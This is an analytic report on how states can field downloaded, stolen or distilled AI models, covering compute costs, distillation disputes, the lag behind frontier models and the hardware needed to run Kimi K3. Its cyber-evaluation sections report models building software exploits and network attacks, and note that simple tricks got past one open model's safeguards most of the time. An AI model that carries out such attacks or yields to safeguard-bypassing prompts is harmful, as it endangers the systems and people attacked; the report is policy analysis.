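# Open-weight and stolen AI models as a shortcut to fielded capability

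## What latent and fielded AI power mean

A modern AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. Producing the file is expensive, and companies in only a few countries produce the most advanced models, but copying the file costs almost nothing. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep them secret, but a spy or disloyal employee might still steal them. A state may therefore be able to use a model that it could not have built.

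This matters for judging how strong states are in AI. The usual method is to count what goes into making models, such as chips, electricity, money and researchers. It works if the states that have these inputs also have the models. Published and stolen weights weaken that connection, and an older distinction from the study of international politics helps explain how.

### Mearsheimer's two kinds of power

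The political scientist John Mearsheimer drew the distinction in *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He defines power as the material assets a state holds. He rejects defining it as getting one's way, partly because nobody could then assess the balance of power until a war had settled it. A state can also win without being the more powerful one, as Russia did when it destroyed Napoleon's army in 1812.

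Mearsheimer defines latent power as the resources that go into armed force, mainly wealth and population. Military power is the armed force itself, above all the army and the air and naval forces that support it. He measures the two separately. An indicator of latent power is useful only while armed force depends on what it measures. For 1816 to 1960, Mearsheimer's indicator combines a state's iron and steel output with its energy consumption, weighted equally. After 1960 he uses gross national product, partly because steel lost its central place in the big industrial economies around 1970.

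A state's military power can also be out of proportion to its latent power. Between 1840 and 1860 the United Kingdom held close to 70 percent of the wealth of Europe's great powers, but it never raised an army that threatened France or Russia, because a large army would have been of little use across the Channel. In 1942 Germany had an economic advantage of more than three to one over the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union built 24,446 tanks that year and Germany built 9,200. States spend different shares of their wealth on arms, get different amounts of weaponry for the money, and choose different kinds of forces.

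In all of these cases a state does more or less with its own wealth, whereas a state that downloads a model uses something that someone else's wealth produced. Weapons imports are a partial precedent, but the seller has to build each tank, charges for it and can stop deliveries. Once a developer has published a model's weights, they can be copied without anyone having to build or sell another model.

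### From chips to use

Applied to AI, latent power is the resources a state could use to produce AI capability. Fielded capability is the AI that its forces, agencies or firms run and use in their work. This is broader than Mearsheimer's military power because it includes civilian uses, such as a tax office running a model. Turning resources into fielded capability takes several steps.

The historian Niall Ferguson, who argues for an arms-control agreement on AI, lists most of the resources that constrain AI power in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). They include training data, chip factories and their lithography machines, electricity, capital, and elite engineers, who he says number in the hundreds. Most people who rank these resources put computing power, or "compute", first. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls compute the most important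 ingredient of frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time. It does so in a 2026 policy paper that favours export controls on chips, so it has a stake in the ranking, but independent analysts have reached much the same view.

**Training.** A model starts as a network of nodes arranged in layers. Each node multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the weight of that connection, adds up the products and passes on a result. At first the weights are arbitrary and the output is nonsense. The developer then feeds in billions or trillions of examples, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026),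 a scientific review advised by more than 30 countries and international bodies. The developer then trains the model further on chosen examples, and finally uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The final training run, which produces the released weights, accounts for less than half of what a developer spends on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and only a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificially generated training data and other research. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, spent $141 million and $216 million over comparable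 twelve-month periods, with about 23 and 12 percent going to final runs. The exact shares are very uncertain because the estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video models. Still, final runs were a minority at all three companies, so anyone who obtains finished weights also avoids the cost of finding out what works.

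**Weights.** Training produces a file of weights, which encodes the model's capabilities but is not yet a usable product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines models with an interface, filters and web access. Somebody also has to build such software around a model to make a military planning tool or a ministry's document search.

**Inference.** To run a finished model is to perform inference. The weights stay fixed, and chips carry out the multiplications afresh for every question. The cost structure is simple enough to write down:

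total cost = F + c × n

Here F is the cost of producing the weights, c the cost of one use and n the number of uses. For a single question, c is far smaller than F. But a developer pays F once per model, while n keeps growing for as long as people use it. Reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, also raise c. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, with around a billion users, split its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. A state that takes over someone else's weights avoids nearly all of F, but it must still pay c × n and have enough chips to deliver many answers at once. For this reason, the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking "National Inference Compute", the rate at which a country can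 sustain model output of a given quality.

A user may want to fine-tune the model, before or after putting it to work, by training it a little further on a smaller set of data, such as maintenance manuals or text in a minority language. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this takes far less compute than the original training, but that users may lack the data, the means to collect and prepare it, or enough compute to fine-tune thoroughly.

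**Use.** The last step is getting people in an organisation to work with the system. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how they assimilate it, and likened the problem to sitting down to a feast with one's jaw wired shut. Forces also keep adjusting AI systems in the field as new information comes in, according to Inkstick's *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics*, which draws on research into how militaries adopt technology.

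Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at West Point's Army Cyber Institute, goes further in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. He argues that these late steps now decide who has the advantage. The physics of the atomic bomb has been in textbooks for most of a century, but fewer than a dozen states have built one, because enriched uranium is scarce and governments can block its movement. AI chips, by contrast, are commercial goods, and AI methods spread through publications and published models. He thinks the scarce resources are now the capacity to run models continuously, including on ships and at forward bases with no reliable link to a data centre, and people who can fit a general model to a particular military problem. The US Army is having trouble keeping such people, and officers in its AI Scholars programme fare worse in promotion than the rest of the force. The argument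 is one officer's opinion and may understate how much export controls can slow a rival down, but it identifies work that a military still has to do after downloading a model.

### Open-weight and closed models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets others use the model only through an app or a programming interface. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model through that interface. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify.

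For a foreign government, the main difference between closed and open-weight models is who controls them. The provider of a closed model can monitor what customers do, fix a flaw for all of them at once, and cut off a user or a whole country. A developer can do none of this once it has published its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models have "no undo button". Even if websites take the file down, copies survive elsewhere.

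People often use "open-weight" and "open source" interchangeably, but most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code. A state can run and modify such a model but cannot retrace the steps that produced it. Technical reports describe some of the training method, often much of it, but the weights themselves give the state little of the ability to build another model.

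### Three routes around the training layer

Someone who downloads or steals a model gets finished weights without paying for training. A downloader gets the version the developer chose to release, usually with the software needed to run it. A thief could get a closed model, which on average is more capable, but might have to work out how to run it and would receive no later corrections. A third route, distillation, means training one model on the outputs of another. It works on closed models too, because the lab doing it doesn't need the original weights, and it gives that lab weights of its own.

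| Step | Download or theft | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, energy, data, researchers | Needs enough for the later steps | Needs enough for a reduced training effort as well |
| Training | Skips it | Shortens it |
| Weights | Receives another developer's | Produces its own |
| Inference | Still has to supply it | Still has to supply it |
| Fine-tuning | Still has to do it, where the task requires it | Still has to do it, where the task requires it |
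| Use by trained people | Still has to organise it | Still has to organise it |

How much distillation shortens training is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The alleged totals ranged from about 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek to over 13 million for MiniMax. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who has helped to train open models, wrote that he thought DeepSeek's exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model. The other two labs together may have gathered 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), which he thought could meaningfully improve the later stages of training.

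Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that the saving in compute is perhaps several-fold, which is probably not enough to make up for a ten-fold disadvantage. Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 was more than ten times that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The size of the student model also matters. When DeepSeek's R1 was used as the teacher for smaller models, a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. A student with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9 percent.

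Reinforcement learning is the harder obstacle. In its most productive form, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces whatever led to the correct attempts. The attempts have to be the model's own, because training on another model's transcripts corrects mistakes that the student may not be making. The lab therefore has to generate them on its own chips, and Lambert notes that this takes up most of the compute in reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI lab that uses distillation itself, describes distilled data as mostly a way to get started, with the real leaps in capability coming from reinforcement learning afterwards. Distillation also requires a stronger teacher, so it cannot push past the frontier alone. A lab that relies on it still has a cluster of chips and a research staff,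 so it would show up in any count of latent power, whereas a ministry that downloads a model might not.

### Does the count still work?

If a state can skip the most expensive step, do chips and researchers still tell an analyst who is strong?

Chip counts could still be a useful measure of how much AI a state can use at once, because chips are needed to run models as well as train them. A state with very few chips can download the best published model and still handle only a few requests at a time. Counts of top researchers seem less likely to remain useful, if Dotterrer is right that the scarce people are the engineers who adapt models.

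Latent AI power also indicates what a state might be able to build later. American leaders watched Soviet growth and science during the Cold War for the same reason. A state that only downloads models has whatever others have already published, and if they stop publishing, it keeps an ageing model and cannot train a successor. How much it loses by relying on others depends first on how far the models it can download trail the best closed ones.

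## Kimi K3 and the gap between downloadable models and the frontier

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, allowing anyone to download the model. K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score on many standard tests (benchmarks) compiled by Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company. It ranked third, behind two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

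K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any open-weight model before it. It is a "mixture of experts" model, which means that most of its weights are divided among 896 sub-networks, called experts, and it uses only 16 of them for each token. An estimated 50 billion weights, less than 2 percent of the total, are used for each token. This reduces the computation needed for each answer, but whoever runs K3 still needs enough memory to hold all the weights.

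Moonshot had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted K3. Within days of the launch it stopped accepting new subscriptions, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Krywko suggests the shortage is one reason to give the weights away, since K3 can then spread by running on other companies' computers.

### The British and American test of K3

Four days before the weights came out, two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported on K3's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

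The first part used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 41 tasks is built on a recent security flaw in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets the flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage it completes. The stages are, in order, reaching the faulty code, crashing the program, reading and writing the program's memory at will, taking control of what the program does next, and running any code on the target.

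K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But K3 did not reach the highest level on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20.

In the second part, called "The Last Ones", the model attacks a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates. Each model got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17, and the best American closed models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times.

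So K3 was well ahead of earlier open models at hacking and well behind the closed leaders, although its general score was close to theirs. The testers called the results preliminary, and there are several reasons to be careful with them:

- They switched off the safeguards on the American closed models to measure the most those models could do, but ordinary customers get them with safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a hostile state choosing between a downloaded K3 and a subscription to a closed model, the practical gap is therefore smaller than the scores suggest. For someone with privileged access to an unrestricted closed model, the full gap applies.
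- Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. K3's overall cyber rating therefore rests on ExploitBench alone, whereas other models' ratings draw on more tasks from more areas of hacking. All 41 tasks concern one piece of software, so K3 could be better or worse at other kinds of attack.
- A limit of 100 million tokens is a choice. A state with plenty of chips could let the model work for longer or try more often, and an attacker may need only one success in ten.
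- The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberate route through it. This affects all the models, so it matters less for the ranking than for what a success means. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone had given it a way in.

### How to count a lag in months

Percentages on a hacking test do not tell a defence ministry much. A lag in months is easier to use, because it estimates how long ago the best closed models could do what a downloaded model can do now. Testers give open and closed models the same tasks, look for the earliest closed model that did about as well as the open one, and subtract the dates:

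lag = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model that matched it

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, on 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks suit a technically minded person with little security experience, and the hardest usually require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

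The lag was longer on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older that was not at the frontier even then. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

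Epoch AI uses a general index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best open models since January had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI used the same index to estimate a gap of three months, or about 7 points.

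Single scores on this index are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (158.2, April 2026). The average lag across several models is more reliable than the lag of a single model, but a change in that average from three months to four could easily be noise.

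Epoch AI also has an index for hacking alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that the top open model was GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, and that it trailed the frontier by six to seven months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 on hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

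| Who measured | What they measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI | Hacking, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
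| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos | Open models in September 2026 | About 7 months |

Epoch AI's two indexes suggest that open models are further behind at hacking than at other things, but CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite. The size of the gap probably depends as much on the choice of tests and models as on the subject.

The measured lag also depends on which releases are available for comparison, because closed models improve in steps. AISI reports that two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before those jumps, and AISI warned that its result could not predict whether open models would make similar gains. Some estimates also measure the lag up to the present instead of to the open model's release.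 Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compared "today's" best open model with closed models from six to seven months before. Measured this way, the lag grows by a month every month until someone publishes a better open model.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era of AI, so no single set of benchmarks can track the gap over the years. They think K3 and GLM-5.3 can do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, which they would not have said of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025.

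All of these methods date a closed model from its release, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. A developer has a finished model before the public does, and sometimes the public never gets it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a measured lag of four months behind that company is really seven. Outsiders seldom know how long the internal period was. Open models have delays too, but shorter ones. K3's weights followed its launch by 11 days, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

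### The strongest downloadable model at the end of 2026

K3 led open models for about three months. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and by 5 November had released its weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). On 27 November it was still the largest open model by number of weights (People's Daily, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026).

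Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, mostly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The company reports 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, gave the model 55, behind only Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. For a few weeks, the best model that was downloadable, or soon would be, was ahead of all but one of the closed models on public sale.

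Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Artificial Analysis scored it at 65, ten points above K3.1 Pro's October score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5.5 had scored 158 in April, so the frontier rose about 16 points in under seven months. The previous rise, 8 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, took more than eight months. At the faster pace, a four-month lag means a bigger difference in ability than it did a year earlier.

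The best open model overall may not be the best at hacking. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data before the release. On Moonshot's in-house test, in which models attack real flaws in software, the published version solved 81 percent of the tasks, less than ten points below the 90.5 percent solved by a copy that had kept the hacking material. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent, and K3 solved only 33.3 percent.

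GLM-5.3 is the open model whose hacking ability outsiders have examined most closely. In an October test by Epoch AI, it used published security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users to work out how to attack the unpatched versions. It built working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The paper's researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI had also assessed the model and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

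### Why the lag is short

Chinese developers made all of these open models with far less computing power than their American rivals have. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as many, to train GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, against GPT-5's 150.0. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but even if it is twice the true figure, OpenAI used more than five times as much computing power for a score 1.8 points higher.

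One explanation is that developers with few chips have learned to use them well. DeepSeek devised a more compact way for a model to store what it has read so far, and a reinforcement learning procedure that needs less computing power. It also improved the mixture-of-experts design that K3 uses. Moonshot says it raised K3's computing efficiency by 250 percent. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) repeats that figure without giving the baseline.

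Epoch AI's Anson Ho doubts that this can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Testing ideas takes chips, so the richest labs can test more of them, even if scarcity pushes a lab towards risky ideas that save compute. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. And when a Chinese lab publishes a good idea, American labs can use it too.

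Labs that follow published research need fewer resources than the labs that lead, because they know what is possible and can skip many failed experiments. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

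Copying still takes time. In Ho's example, a training run takes three months and can start only after the lab has worked out what the leader did. That delay is close to the measured lag and may explain a good part of it.

 

Developers may have computing power that official figures miss. Ho notes that Chinese labs can smuggle chips or rent them in foreign data centres. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips that American rules bar from China. If the accusation is true, K3 is weaker evidence than it appears that labs can manage with less computing power.

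Ho thinks open models have stayed roughly the same distance behind the frontier because the difference in computing power has not changed much either. That distance could now grow, because American companies are spending enormous sums on data centres while export controls hold Chinese companies back. Tang Jie of Z.ai has himself suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

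### The dispute over distillation

The remaining explanation is distillation, which has become a diplomatic dispute. Anthropic accused the three Chinese labs of it in February 2026, five months before Moonshot launched K3. Anthropic's totals imply that Moonshot accounted for roughly three million exchanges with Claude. In April, the White House issued a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4.

In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had illegally distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). If true, this would help explain how quickly Chinese models have improved, but two models' outputs can also be similar because both were trained on the same public text, which now includes a great deal written by American models.

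Chinese state media leave distillation out of their accounts. People's Daily credits "rapid architectural innovation and continuous technological breakthroughs", and Xinhua presents open weights as a way to bring AI to poorer countries that American companies would shut out. Both outlets have an obvious interest in their version, as Anthropic, which sells closed models, has in its own. The two versions are compatible, since a lab can invent a better architecture and train it partly on a rival model's answers.

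How much the answers help is the harder question. Ho collected what evidence there is:

- Researchers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion from Claude. So the alleged amounts were large enough to matter.
- The savings differ enormously between tests. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the students matched models with several times more pre-training on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the saving was a hundredfold or more. A gain that varies so much from test to test is a poor guide to general ability.
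- Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Its makers changed other things too, so a factor of six is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.
- OpenAI's small GPT-5 mini, which Ho treats as distilled from GPT-5, lost to it in only about 56 percent of head-to-head votes by users. It does noticeably worse on questions that need a lot of knowledge.

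Ho's estimate of a several-fold saving in compute rests on this evidence. None of it measures what Moonshot gained for K3, and nobody outside the company can measure that.

Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3's existing weights and reports spending much more compute on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. Gains made that way depend more on the lab's chips and the quality of its practice tasks than on transcripts from Claude. A closed model could still have helped write or grade those tasks, so K3.1 Pro is only partial evidence that Moonshot can improve its models without relying on closed ones.

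### Would open models stay close without it?

Ho's estimate allows a rough calculation of how long a lab would need to catch up if American companies stopped distillation completely. If distillation saves a factor of four in compute, the lab would have to quadruple its compute to do as well without it. The computing capacity that the world adds each quarter is doubling about every nine months, so a lab whose supply grew at that rate would need 18 months to make up the difference with chips alone. Export controls could lengthen that time for a Chinese lab. Better methods would shorten it, as would the lab's own pre-training and reinforcement learning, which produce most of a model's abilities.

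Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to chosen partners from April 2026, so Chinese labs could not easily have collected its answers. By August, Z.ai had GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues put in the same class for building complete attacks without human help. This suggests withholding a model does not keep its abilities out of reach for long. But Z.ai could have learned instead from GPT-5.5, which had made a similar jump and which OpenAI sold to the public from late April. Epoch AI's index also puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, so Fasano and colleagues may have rated it too highly.

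A complete block is unlikely. Companies that sell access to a model have to show its answers to customers, and an account in a third country is hard to tell from any other. Chinese labs can also learn from one another's published weights, although that only helps the weaker ones catch up with K3.1 Pro. The most effective block would be for American companies to stop selling their best models widely, but that would cost them revenue and lengthen the lag for all users abroad, including allies.

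On this evidence, open models would probably still follow the frontier without distillation, but perhaps a year or more behind it instead of several months. For a state that only downloads models, it matters at least as much that companies keep publishing them. Companies have changed their minds in both directions. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1, Meta moved away from open models, and Alibaba leaned towards closed releases in early 2026 before announcing in July that it would publish the 2.4-trillion-weight Qwen3.8.

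## The computing power needed to field a downloaded model

Kimi K3 is free to download, but it is too large to fit in an ordinary computer's working memory. How much hardware a state needs to run it depends on how much memory one copy takes up and how many people or programs use it at the same time.

### Fitting K3 into memory

Accelerators work fastest on weights held in their own memory. K3 uses only a few of its experts for any one token, but the next token may need different ones, so all 2.8 trillion weights have to be within reach. The memory they take up is a simple product:

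memory for weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

A model with 2.8 trillion weights takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight and 1.4 terabytes at half a byte. Nvidia's H200, an accelerator from 2024, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 20 H200s at one byte per weight and 10 at half a byte.

Moonshot published K3 at roughly half a byte per weight. It used the MXFP4 format, in which each weight takes four bits and every group of 32 weights shares a scaling factor, for a total of about 1.5 terabytes. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists several parts that Moonshot left in a larger format, including the attention layers, which relate each token to the earlier ones. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded the files and counted 1,561 gigabytes, according to its *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). Moonshot also trained K3 in this format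 from the fine-tuning stage onward, so the four-bit version is not a compressed copy of a better model.

At that size the weights need 12 H200s, but in practice the number is 16. The usual method splits every layer evenly across the accelerators, so their number must divide both K3's 96 attention heads and the 7,168 numbers the model uses to represent each token. The only options are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and 16 is the smallest that provides enough memory.

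The accelerators also need memory for the cache, a compact record of everything the model has read and written so far in each conversation. In July a user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that, with K3 running on 16 H200s, the weights took up 102.75 gigabytes on each accelerator and the cache had 7.95. That was room for about 309,000 tokens, shared among all users. With 54 requests at once, each could have had about 5,700 tokens, or a dozen pages of text, although K3 can in principle read a million. Hyperstack's 32 older H100s had room for only about 140,000 tokens in total, although the server's advertised limit was the full million.

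Newer accelerators make this easier. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that one server with eight Nvidia B300s is enough, though the model "can barely fit". *Kimi K3*, the guide for the rival program SGLang, lists 16 B200s, 16 H200s, 32 H100s or 32 of Huawei's Ascend A3 cards.

These are minimums. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more accelerators with fast links between them, because the accelerators spend most of their time exchanging results. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 on 192 combinations of hardware layout and network settings, and communication took up 89 percent of the time on average. So a state with 64 accelerators in one well-connected room has much more usable capacity than one with 64 scattered across eight ministries.

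### From one copy to national use

The number of people a set of accelerators can serve is

users = A × r × T ÷ d

where A is the number of accelerators, r the tokens each one handles per second, T the number of seconds they are in use per day, and d the tokens each user gets through in a day. For round-the-clock use T is 86,400. For office staff working eight hours it is 28,800, since the accelerators mostly sit idle at night.

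The value of r is the hardest to estimate. The cloud company Lambda tested K3 on 16 B200s with 32 requests at a time, each with about 8,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. The cluster processed 1,492 tokens per second, 298 of them output, which gives an r of about 93 tokens per second per GPU. That is probably low, since a cluster usually processes more tokens per second when it has more requests to work on.

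If an official makes 20 requests a day of the size Lambda tested, each consisting of a long document and a reasoned answer, then d is about 205,000 tokens.

Sixteen B200s could serve about 210 such officials in a working day. A ministry office of 50 would use about a quarter of that capacity but would still need all sixteen to run one copy of the model.

**10,000 analysts.** At 210 people per set of 16, they need 48 sets, or 768 accelerators.

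Running **100,000 agents**, which are programs that work without a break, takes 50,000 B200 accelerators because each B200 can run two. In Lambda's test, each of the 32 requests received about 9 output tokens per second, which is slow but usable for unattended work. At that speed, an agent processes about 4 million tokens a day, including input.

A very large cloud company pays about $1.70 an hour to own and run a B200, based on the price per million tokens that SemiAnalysis publishes for each accelerator. A ministry would pay more. Nvidia rates a server with eight B200s at up to 14.3 kilowatts, and cooling requires additional power.

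| | Office of 50 | 10,000 analysts | 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | 10 million | 2 billion | 400 billion |
| B200s needed for K3 | 16 | 768 | 50,000 |
| Cost per year | $240,000 | $11 million | $745 million |
| Power | 29 kilowatts | 1.4 megawatts | 89 megawatts |

The office is paying mostly for control. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, so the same 50 people could use K3 through Moonshot's service for about $14,000 a year, but they would be sending their documents to a company in Beijing. For the analysts, Moonshot would charge about $2.8 million, a quarter of the cost of owning the accelerators. Most of that difference comes from owned accelerators sitting idle on nights and weekends, when a commercial host can serve other customers.

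The figure for agents is the least certain. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* measured 3,976 tokens per second on each B200, 43 times Lambda's figure. The test replayed real sessions of coding agents, which reread their own history at every step. The server caches that history instead of recomputing it, but the measured throughput appears to include the cached tokens. Counted this way, an agent also uses many more tokens a day. If it used ten times as many, 100,000 agents would need about 11,700 B200s, costing some $175 million a year. The factor of ten is a guess, and a reasonable range for 100,000 agents is probably 10,000 to 50,000 accelerators.

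The type of accelerator may matter as much as the number. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, Nvidia's GB300 handled 169 times as many tokens per second as an H200. Nvidia, which benefits when customers upgrade, advertises up to 80 times the output per megawatt. The newer chips can calculate directly with four-bit weights, while an H200 has to convert them while running.

I would not read 169 as a general handicap, though, because SemiAnalysis' H200 result is the same at several speeds per user, which suggests that it rests on one measurement.

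The user on Hugging Face got 147 output tokens per second from 16 H200s, about half what Lambda got from 16 B200s, even though Lambda's accelerators also had to process much longer inputs.

### A smaller model, or Huawei's accelerators

Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's model from earlier in 2026, has one trillion weights and scored about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6* lists eight H200s as enough to run it, half as many as K3 needs.

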